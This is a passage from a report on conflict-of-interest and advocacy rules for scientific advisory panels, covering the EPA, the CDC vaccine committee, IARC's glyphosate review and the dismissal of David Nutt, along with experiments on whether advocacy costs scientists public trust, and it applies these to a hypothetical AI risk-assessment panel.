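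But the directive exempted grants from state, local and tribal governments, and it did not bar scientists who took money from the companies that the EPA regulates. It mostly affected university researchers, because they are the ones who apply for grants to study pollution. Some had to choose between their grant and their seat. The share of university scientists on the EPA's main Science Advisory Board fell, and its new chair, chosen by Pruitt, was a Texas state toxicologist who had opposed tighter limits on ozone.

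Scientists and environmental groups challenged the directive in several courts, and in 2020 they won three rulings:

- In February a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had not given a good enough reason for abandoning its earlier policy, under which a grant did not by itself disqualify an adviser. In April she struck down the ban on grant holders.
- In March the federal appeals court in Boston revived another challenge. It held that courts could enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements on balance and inappropriate influence. Courts had disagreed about this for years, and Walters, in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, had examined the dispute.
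- In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. also found that the EPA had failed to explain its change of policy.

The EPA lost these cases mainly because it had explained itself badly. None of the courts ruled out treating an EPA grant as a conflict of interest, so a future administrator could try again with better evidence.

The rulings did not reinstate the old members either. In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the committee that advises on air pollution, and recruited new members. He said he was repairing the damage of the previous years. The second Trump administration dismissed both committees again in January 2025. Officials who control appointments can replace a committee without a conflict rule, but having one gives them a more respectable reason to do so.

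### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the CDC committee that recommends who should receive which vaccines and when. In a newspaper article, Kennedy said he dismissed them to restore public trust, according to AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows*. He said the committee was full of conflicts of interest, and had earlier told the Senate that 97% of its members had them.

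Accounts differ on where Kennedy got the 97%. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces it to a 2009 audit of forms that advisers to all the CDC's committees had submitted in 2007. The audit found that nearly all the forms were incomplete, which doesn't mean that nearly all the advisers had conflicts. Others say he was citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Both documents were too old to describe the people he dismissed.

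*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025), published two months after the dismissals, examined the conflicts that members reported at 99 ACIP meetings between 2000 and 2024. Kanter had written the 2014 study of drug committees as Pham-Kanter, and Lurie had led the 2006 one. The share of members reporting a conflict at an average meeting fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. From 2016 onwards it averaged 6.2%, or less than one person at a typical meeting of about 14 voting members.

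Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants. Fewer than 1% of members at an average meeting since 2016 had reported consulting fees, shares or royalties, which benefit the expert personally. These figures could be too low, because they depend on what members chose to disclose, or too high, because the CDC's data include past relationships and some ties that the government would not have treated as conflicts. Kennedy was right that conflicts had once been common on the committee, but the data give little support for dismissing every member in 2025. Recusing the few members with a conflict would have dealt with the problem he described.

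However, the dismissals changed the committee's general view of vaccines, which recusal would not have done. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* notes that Kennedy's replacements included critics of vaccines. At least two of them had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. That is also a financial tie, although it would tempt an expert to find fault with a vaccine rather than praise it.

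The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had not complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act when he chose the new members, whom Murphy called "distinctly unqualified" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The judge blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken, including one to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine. He also blocked a separate CDC decision to cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

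The Trump administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer argued that ACIP could not meet because the courts might block any new members too. The Boston appeals court hearing the case had held in 2020 that the balance requirement was enforceable. Its chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The court could therefore agree that Kennedy broke the law and still overturn the block.

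By the October hearing, ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The committee also decides which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme covers. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but they can't make those decisions. In June the government gave ACIP a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, and it is accepting nominations for new members until December 31, 2026, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the groups that sued.

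### How much expertise is a strict rule worth?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a committee without the knowledge it needs. In September 2005 an FDA committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, was bad for the heart. No cardiologist participated, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The committee backed the drug. A few weeks later, cardiologists outside the FDA published an analysis linking it to heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and its developer abandoned it the following year. We can't know whether a cardiologist at the meeting would have noticed the danger, but the committee would have had a better chance.

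In the early 1990s, FDA commissioner David Kessler asked a panel of experts to look at financial conflicts because they were affecting the agency's ability to use its committees, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*. The Searle Civil Justice Institute later reported that commentators inside and outside the FDA feared that strict limits on these conflicts would make its decisions worse. The fear is strongest for rare diseases and new technologies, where a handful of people may do most of the research. An AI committee could easily have the same problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

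But agencies can exaggerate how hard it is to find experts without conflicts. In the 2006 study, 7 of the FDA's 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, while the rate on the anaesthetics committee was 51%. Lurie and colleagues inferred from this that the other committees could do better if they tried. Some fields have fewer independent experts than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that every committee could match the best ones. The vaccine data are more persuasive because the same two committees greatly reduced their conflicts over time and continued to work.

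The evidence from drug committees favours a rule that treats some financial ties more strictly than others. An agency could exclude anyone on the sponsor's own advisory board, where the difference in voting was largest, and be more lenient towards a researcher with grants from several competing companies. This would exclude fewer experts than banning every tie, and remove more of the apparent bias than disclosure alone. Lurie and colleagues suggested also considering the amount of money. They wanted committees with no conflicts if possible, but would have accepted smaller conflicts if members disclosed them several days before the meeting.

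An agency can also get an expert's knowledge without giving her a vote, by having her present the evidence, answer questions and leave before the committee deliberates. One member in the 2006 study did something similar. The FDA had recused him because he had invented a competing product, so he spoke during the public part of the meeting and told the committee about his invention.

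## Should an expert who has campaigned on an issue be allowed to assess it?

An expert who has campaigned on an issue may know more about it than almost anyone else, but may also find it hard to admit that the danger is smaller than she claimed. Rules on financial conflicts rarely help, since neither US law nor the UN climate panel treats a policy commitment as a conflict of interest. Several scientific bodies have written rules for this case. They generally let the expert contribute what she knows, but disagree about whether she may help decide the conclusion. The question matters for AI because Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and also argues publicly for particular policies.

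### How the National Academies treat strong opinions

The US National Academies, the parent body of the council that published the Red Book, appoint thousands of experts to advisory committees every year. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025) is stricter about financial conflicts than about opinions. A financial conflict rules a candidate out unless the Academies can't find someone available who has the right expertise and no conflict. A candidate who holds a strong opinion, or is closely associated with a group that has taken a strong position, may serve as long as new evidence or discussion could change her mind. The Academies may need to add members with contrasting views.

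Suppose the Academies set up a committee on the risk of AI hacking. One candidate is a security researcher who testified for the outside-test bill and sits, unpaid, on the board of a campaign group. If the group has no financial stake in the committee's conclusions, she has no conflict of interest. She would still have to disclose the testimony and the board seat, because the policy covers public positions taken in the past five years by her or by an organisation she worked with. The Academies might then look for a member who had opposed the bill. If she sat on the board of an AI company instead, even unpaid, she would normally be excluded from the committee.

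The Red Book committee's stricter rule would have excluded the security researcher, because she had already taken a public position.

The Academies' approach relies on two judgments that outsiders can't easily check: whether a candidate is open-minded, when few people would describe themselves as closed-minded, and what counts as balance. The Academies recently chose a provisional committee to examine whether government-funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. The Animal Welfare Institute, in *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, complained that 10 of the committee's 13 members had used animals in their own research, and that only three had expertise in the alternatives, two of whom also used animals. The institute is a campaign group with its own view, but its complaint is about the kind of policy commitment that the Academies say they balance.

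### Medical panels that separate advice from voting

Doctors who write treatment guidelines call this problem "intellectual conflict". A surgeon who has spent 20 years promoting an operation may struggle to conclude that patients are better off without it, even if she has no financial stake in the answer. Some guideline panels let such people discuss the evidence but not vote.

The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, for a guideline on inflamed gallbladders, lets members with a significant financial, personal or intellectual conflict join every discussion of the evidence, but excludes them from the debate and vote on the final recommendations. A Canadian task force on preventive care goes further and gives no vote to any of the clinical specialists who advise it. For its *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy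 and the postpartum period*, the specialists explained clinical issues, took part in working group discussions and reviewed the final text, but only task force members made the recommendation. Canada's 2017 opioid guideline was also meant to have a voting panel without financial or intellectual conflicts, according to Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues (2020), in *Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach*.

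Panels define intellectual conflicts of interest differently. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* does not allow panel members to vote if they wrote a paper it uses as evidence. An AI panel with that rule would bar anyone who had published a relevant test of the hacking model from voting, including researchers who had never expressed an opinion on policy.

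It is hard to say whether any of this changes the recommendations. Researchers who studied FDA drug committees could recount the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest, because those members had voted. A panel that takes away such experts' votes cannot be checked this way, but it could ask them to write down how they would have voted and publish the comparison afterwards, which would take almost no effort. Until panels do something like this, the case for the rule rests on the plausible idea that people defend positions they have already taken, and on the reassurance the rule gives readers.

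### The cancer agency's "invited specialist"

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, faced a severe test of a similar rule in 2015. IARC decides whether things such as chemicals, viruses and jobs can cause cancer. Under its limited mandate, its reports make no recommendations about regulation or legislation. It also does only the first of the Red Book's four steps. It judges how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how likely the substance is to do so at the doses people encounter.

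A working group of outside scientists writes each report and agrees on the classification. The current rules (IARC, 2019) require everyone to first declare public statements and positions on the subject, as well as financial interests. An expert with vital knowledge but a serious conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist". She may join the discussions and help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance, but she may not write about the cancer data, chair the meeting or take part in the classification.

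In March 2015 an IARC working group of 16 met to consider glyphosate, the weedkiller that EFSA would assess later that year. IARC invited Christopher Portier, an American scientist with a part-time role at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group. IARC considered that role a conflict of interest, so it made him an invited specialist and disclosed the conflict two months before the meeting. The working group concluded that glyphosate was probably carcinogenic.

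Critics argued that Portier should not have been at the meeting. He told Reuters (*Scientists take sides*, 2016) that his position had "the appearance of being a conflict of interest" but was not a real one, because he did no work on pesticides for the group. He drew more criticism for what he did afterwards. In November 2015 he led a letter in which 96 scientists urged a senior EU official to disregard EFSA's more reassuring assessment and prefer IARC's. EFSA's director dismissed the letter as "Facebook science". A law firm suing Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, also hired him. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) acknowledged this in an article defending him.

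Leaders of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology took up the allegations in late 2017. They warned that they might reconsider American funding for IARC, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *US House science committee warns IARC it ‘may reconsider taxpayer funding’*. In February 2018 the committee held a hearing on the glyphosate review, titled *In Defense of Scientific Integrity*.

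IARC's director, Wild (2018), replied that Portier had not belonged to the working group or the subgroups that reviewed the evidence, and that nobody at the meeting had reported undue influence by him, including an observer from Monsanto and a representative of the US Environmental Protection Agency. IARC also said it knew of no contract at the time between Portier and lawyers in glyphosate cases. Environmental Health News (2017) reported that Monsanto's observer, the epidemiologist Tom Sorahan, had assured the company that the meeting followed the rules. This is strong evidence that the procedure was followed, because Monsanto had good reason to want to hear the opposite.

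IARC's defence was weaker on how glyphosate got onto its agenda. In April 2014 Portier chaired the advisory group that suggested what IARC should assess next. IARC (2018) pointed out that the group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 candidates, and that the agency's own staff chose the five for the 2015 meeting. But Wild (2017) had told Congress that Portier declared nothing in April 2014 that anyone could see as a conflict. Reuters had reported that IARC's website listed him in 2013 as a senior collaborating scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund. Unless he had left and come back, the agency treated his tie to the campaign group as a problem when he helped assess a chemical, but not when he advised on which chemicals to assess.

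Portier could still persuade the working group despite the limits on his role. He saw the drafts and spoke at the meeting, and we can't know whether the group would have reached the same conclusion without him. But a body invites a specialist so that its members will listen to him, and these members were free to disagree.

The limits did not protect IARC's reputation either. Keeping Portier away would have removed one line of attack, but critics also claimed that someone had edited the draft to make glyphosate look worse, and that the panel had ignored unpublished results from a large American study of farm workers. IARC answered that the working group had made the edits because a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist gave too little information to be checked, and that IARC's rules allowed only published data. It blamed most of the attacks on the agrochemical industry, which faced hundreds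 of lawsuits from cancer patients. With that much at stake, the industry would probably have attacked any panel that reached the same conclusion.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Portier's critics feared that his outside commitments had influenced an assessment. When the British government dismissed David Nutt in 2009, it complained that an assessor had attacked its policy.

Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology (the study of how drugs affect the brain), chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. UK law puts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A, and the Home Secretary decides each drug's class after taking the council's advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 gives the council a role in policy as well as science, requiring it to advise on whatever measures it thinks the government should take, even if ministers haven't asked.

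Ministers usually agreed with it. They accepted 20 of the 21 recommendations in its 2008 report on cannabis but rejected the one on classification, and moved the drug up from class C to class B in January 2009. That month Nutt published a journal article comparing the risks of ecstasy, a class A drug, with those of horse riding. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, criticised him in Parliament and he apologised. *Scientific Advice and Government*, by the Labour MP Jones (2009), notes that the government's own chief scientific adviser then wrote to Smith to express concern about her criticism.

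In July Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London. The research centre that had invited him published an edited version on October 29, according to *Open letter to the Home Secretary* by its director, Garside. In that version Nutt said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, and that those who wanted ecstasy moved to a lower drug class had won the intellectual argument. On October 30 Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed Nutt.

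Johnson wrote in his letter that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (Times Higher Education, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He told MPs that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise" the government's drugs policy (The Independent, *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*). In a television interview, he said that a chief adviser could not also campaign against government decisions: "You can do one or the other, you can't do both" (Smith 2009, LabourList).

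Nutt replied that scientific advice and policy overlap, and here they clearly did. His statement about psychosis was risk assessment, while his view that ecstasy belonged in a lower class was policy advice, which the council had a legal duty to give. Arguing publicly for that change after ministers had decided was closer to advocacy. But the classes are supposed to reflect how harmful drugs are, so a chair who reports that a class A drug is less dangerous than people think criticises the policy even if he never mentions it. Johnson's rule would have been easier to follow if the assessment hadn't contradicted the government's position.

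Some of Johnson's account was also questionable. He told MPs that Nutt had started the October debate without warning his department, but later conceded that officials had known about the article and the lecture in advance, according to Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. Garside said Nutt had not mentioned his government role in the lecture or given the impression that he spoke for the council.

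Two members of the council resigned within days. On November 10 Johnson met those who remained, and three more resigned, according to Cannabis NI. *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council* (Omand, 2010) put the final number at seven, not counting Nutt. Nutt went on to found an independent committee on drugs. The Home Secretary promised to write to the council with his reasons before publicly rejecting its advice in future.

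### The rules that followed the Nutt case

The government then wrote rules for all its independent scientific advisers. In a draft from December 2009, it asked ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position", which would have been an odd duty for advisers valued for their independence. Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that ministers dropped that phrase after scientists objected, but kept a statement that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

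The final version of the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) lets advisers publish their research, speak to the media and explain their advice in public, even when it conflicts with government policy. Advisers must make clear in what capacity they are speaking and accept that ministers may weigh things other than science. Ministers must not reject advice before it is published, and must explain their decisions publicly, especially when those decisions go against the advice.

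Nutt could have defended his lecture under these principles. But a minister could have argued that accusing Smith of distorting research undermined "mutual trust", which the principles don't define. Groups representing scientists were divided over the phrase, according to Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010).

Omand, a retired civil servant who had once run the Home Office, also considered whether to separate the council's technical advice, such as how a drug affects the body, from its advice on prevention and reducing harm. Everyone he consulted preferred to keep the two together. They thought the advice was better when pharmacologists discussed a drug with people who taught teenagers about it or treated addicts. Many of them sat on the council or worked with it, so they had reason to like its structure, but their argument resembles the one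 the Red Book committee made about chemicals.

### Independent SAGE

Scientists who want to press for a policy can also do so through a separate body, as some British researchers did during the Covid pandemic. The government's advisers met as the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In April 2020 the government had still not published a list of its members, and newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended its meetings. In May a former government chief scientific adviser, David King, launched a rival group, Independent SAGE. It broadcast its meetings online and openly recommended policies. That July it called for the UK to try to eliminate the virus rather than live with a low level of infection.

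King had no official post to lose, so he could criticise ministers in a way that Nutt could not. The public also heard scientists argue about the evidence when much of the official discussion was still private. In September 2020, for example, SAGE listed a short lockdown among the measures for ministers to consider immediately. Ministers chose weaker restrictions, and the public learned of the advice only when the government released the minutes three weeks later.

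The separation was far from complete. Independent SAGE campaigned on policy, but it also assessed the evidence itself rather than simply using SAGE's findings. A few of its members, including the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, also advised the government through one of SAGE's subgroups. Critics complained that the similar names would confuse people about whom each group spoke for. Independent SAGE's influence is hard to judge because opposition politicians, doctors and official advisers were often asking for tougher measures at the same time.

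### Who is left if campaigners can't take part?

People who study a danger closely tend to form views about it, and some campaign on those views. Barring campaigners from a panel could therefore leave it with people who know little about the danger or don't worry about it. The IAP, an international network of science academies, decided against rigid rules partly for this reason. It noted that the most competent people in a field often hold a variety of positions, and that a panel may need one strong view to balance another.

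Suppose 20 specialists have studied the hacking model and are evenly split over how dangerous it is. The worried specialists have more reason than the others to campaign for restrictions.

| | Think the danger is serious | Think the danger is minor |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 10 | 10 |
| Have campaigned | 7 | 1 |
| Left after excluding campaigners | 3 | 9 |

The rule applies equally to both sides, yet it turns an even split into a three-to-one majority. If most of the unworried specialists had instead lobbied against regulation on behalf of AI companies, the same rule would leave a mostly worried panel. Before excluding campaigners, an organisation should count how many specialists on each side would remain.

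A panel can easily lose the people who know most about a danger, as seems to have happened with opioid painkillers. *Drivers of the opioid crisis* examined guidelines from the years when American doctors prescribed the most opioids, and flagged six for "panel stacking", or leaving out people likely to disagree. In all six, fewer than 10% of the panel's members had expertise in addiction. Addiction specialists saw the harm from these drugs first-hand, so they were the people most likely to have argued for caution. Nobody needed a formal rule to keep them out. The count doesn't prove that including more of them would have changed the guidelines.

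A weakness of the objection is that experts can hold strong views for reasons other than close study. Some people study a danger because they were already worried about it, so the 20 specialists may not have been a fair sample. Campaigning can also harden an opinion. A researcher who has told senators that the hacking model could shut down hospitals would be embarrassed to report a year later that the safeguards work. If the danger is minor, the panel with nine unworried members is closer to the truth.

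Letting campaigners speak but not vote solves only part of the problem. The panel would hear what all 20 specialists know, but 9 of the 12 people voting would still think the danger was minor. Giving the vote to scientists from neighbouring fields, as the Canadian task force does with its generalists, avoids this, but those scientists must then rely on experts whose work they may not be able to check.

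IARC has a more precise method for its full members. Most of them have published research on the substance or its links to cancer, so many would lose their vote under the Japanese rule. IARC instead makes sure that people with no connection to a study write or review its summary and lead the discussion. It says decades of experience have shown that the overwhelming majority of its experts are committed to judging the evidence objectively. That is the agency's view of its own system, but the method does address bias when it is most likely, and it keeps the expert for the rest of the meeting.

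An AI panel could treat the security researcher the same way. She could help estimate how often attackers would succeed, while someone else led the discussion of any test she had cited in her testimony. Before the work started, she and a member who had opposed the bill could each write down what result would change their minds. If she wrote that no result would, the panel would have a good reason to leave her out, whichever side she was on.

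## Do scientists lose public trust when they advocate?

Scientists who campaign for a policy usually lose little public trust, and sometimes none. They lose more when they take a political party's side, mostly among people who support the other party. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell some people about a scientist who advocates and others about one who doesn't, then compare how much each group trusts the scientist. This isolates the effect of advocacy, which is not possible with the UN climate panel's public controversies. Most of the experiments took place in the United States and concerned climate change, and none featured an AI expert.

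### Calling for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. They surveyed 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. According to a co-author's account in The Conversation, each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The post came in six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding, for example that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or backed a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants.

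Wilson's credibility fell noticeably in only one version, in which he called for more nuclear power plants. Even then the drop was slight, according to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. People's trust in the wider scientific community also held up. Kotcher concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the results but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

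The experiment gave participants only mild exposure to advocacy. They saw a post announcing an interview, not the interview itself, and rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated.

The nuclear result suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers, Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,453 Americans. Each read an opinion article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another also proposed a mild law to warn the public, such as one for hand-washing signs in restaurants. A third proposed a more controversial law, such as one for compulsory annual flu shots. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale,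 compared with describing the danger alone.

| Topic | Law to warn the public | More controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one. His credibility fell when he advocated compulsory flu shots, the proposal participants considered most controversial. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The researchers had mislabelled the scale, numbering its eight buttons only up to seven, but this affected every group equally. If the same pattern holds for AI, an evaluator's risk of losing credibility by backing a bill would depend on how controversial the bill was.

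Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, showed 8,441 people in ten countries short news items about fictional scientists. Some items added that the scientist was outspoken about the issue publicly and on social media. People rated these scientists as slightly more honest, by only 0.028 points on a four-point scale, and as no more or less competent. The researchers called this behaviour activism, but the scientists never demanded a policy, and the team deliberately avoided polarised topics such as climate change and vaccines. The result suggests that speaking up about one's own research doesn't harm trust, but the experiment didn't test the effect of lobbying.

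### Joining protests

Two newer studies looked at scientists who do more than write articles. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and the rest mentioned no scientist.

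The scientist's involvement did not reduce people's trust in environmental scientists generally, and the researchers found no sign that Republicans reacted differently from Democrats. But it didn't help the protesters either, since people who read about the scientist were no more opposed to drilling and gave no more to climate groups when they could donate part of a $100 prize they might win.

This experiment couldn't show whether the scientist damaged his own credibility by getting involved, because he at least endorsed the protest in every version that mentioned him. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In its first experiment, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who explained research to the public. Participants considered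 the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally.

In the second experiment, 636 Americans compared a scientist who had been arrested for blocking trains with one who taught and organised lectures. The arrested scientist again seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and this time people also trusted the scientist's whole field less. Thürmer and colleagues describe the negative effects of activism as small but reliable, and estimate the effect in the first experiment at about 0.15 standard deviations.

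The wording of the first experiment may have contributed to the difference. The activist said "I don't see a strong divide between my research world and my activist world", while the other scientist claimed to speak as a neutral expert. Participants may have been reacting to that admission as much as to the rallies. If so, the experiment is some evidence that scientists benefit from keeping research and activism apart, or at least from saying that they do.

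### Taking a party's side

Scientists lose more trust when they appear partisan. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) analysed the Twitter accounts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with political posts based on real ones, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000. The table compares each kind of academic with a politically neutral one.

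| Academic's posts | Loss of credibility | Drop in people's willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

Academics on both sides lost more trust when their posts were more strongly partisan. The average losses were uneven partly because strongly Republican academics lost trust with both parties. Democrats trusted them less, and even Republicans preferred moderate Republican academics. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral academics about equally, so nearly all of a Democratic academic's loss of trust came from Republicans.

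Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who help decide which experts the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican scientists as 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to choose their opinion pieces for a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the reductions were 5% and 2%, which could be due to chance. The researchers think the reductions differed by party because so many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists penalized Democratic scientists as much, or nearly as much, as liberal journalists penalized Republican ones.

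Another test with invented economists suggests that neutrality may not protect an assessor. Some of the economists shared research on a politically charged topic without revealing their own politics, but Republicans still found them less credible if the research clashed with Republican views. An AI evaluator that never endorses anything could similarly lose some readers' trust just by publishing a finding they dislike.

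Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, he told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. He then analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

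Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Biden rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed and 0.63 lower for being unbiased. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 takes someone from the middle of the sample to about the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* barely rose. Hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate, and the endorsement did not measurably increase support for Biden.

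The loss of trust also made Trump supporters less willing to read *Nature*'s medical information, even though it had nothing to do with the journal's politics. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, while the Delta variant was spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had.

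Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell much less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data for the Institute for Replication and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists as a whole.

### Do people want scientists to advocate?

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey that asks people directly whether they approve of advocacy by scientists. It covered 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. The other 77% includes people who chose the neutral answer, typically about a quarter of respondents on questions of this kind. Opposition to scientists telling politicians their findings was only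 slightly less common, at 19%, so many of the people who dislike advocacy may want scientists to stay away from politics altogether.

The survey took place online, and in some countries only in English or French, so it probably included too many educated people, who were also more likely to approve of scientists getting involved in policy. *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) argues that people in different countries interpret the survey's questions about trust differently, so the average scores are not comparable. When Yang and Ma adjusted for this, using the two parts of the trust scale that they could align, 62 of the 68 countries changed places in the ranking. Their criticism doesn't affect the 23% figure, which comes from a separate question, but it is a good reason to ignore claims that one country trusts scientists slightly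 more than another.

Americans' approval of scientists' advocacy depends heavily on party. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans. In a smaller survey of about 900 Americans and Germans, which a co-author described in Scientific American, most people in both countries wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged.

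Approval can also change quickly. *An anchor in troubled times*, which analysed German surveys, found that 81% of people in April 2020 wanted political decisions about Covid to be based on science. In September 2019, 56% had said the same about climate policy. Yet Germans also became more likely to say scientists should not get involved in politics. They apparently wanted scientists to inform political decisions without taking part in politics, which is close to the aim of a mandate limit.

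Answers to general questions like these are a poor guide to how people react to a particular scientist. Someone may approve of advocacy in principle and still distrust a scientist who wants to make flu shots compulsory.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments tested different kinds of behaviour. Wilson supported a policy related to his own research, while *Nature* supported a candidate. Zhang explains why this matters using Donner's scale of scientists' public statements, which runs from reporting facts to calling for political tactics such as protests. Donner expects the risk to rise as a statement depends more on the speaker's values. Urging people to vote for Biden is near the far end of the scale. It also shows Trump supporters that the journal is on the other side in every dispute between the parties, whereas support for limits on coal plants reveals much less about a scientist's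 politics.

Surprise also seems to matter. Before describing the endorsement, Zhang asked people how likely it was that *Nature* had made one. Trump supporters who considered it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. Few people are surprised when a climate scientist wants lower emissions, which could help explain why Wilson lost so little trust by saying so.

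Average changes in trust can hide a large loss among opponents, which matters to an evaluator whose bill needs votes from both parties. Across all the Biden and Trump supporters in Zhang's analysis, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, less than a third of the fall among Trump supporters. The average can also stay the same when trust rises on one side and falls on the other. Thürmer and colleagues describe a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' worsened.

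But opponents don't always react badly. The oil-drilling experiment tested for a backlash among Republicans and found none. Republicans did trust environmental scientists much less than Democrats did, but this was also true when the story mentioned no scientist.

People also judge why a scientist is speaking. Beall and colleagues found that Wilson's proposals affected his credibility partly by changing readers' views of his motives, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or persuade it. *There is not one public*, a 2026 study of American audiences, cites a 2016 poll in which only 32% thought that the best available science influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Giving up campaigning may not persuade people who doubt a scientist's motives that those motives are good.

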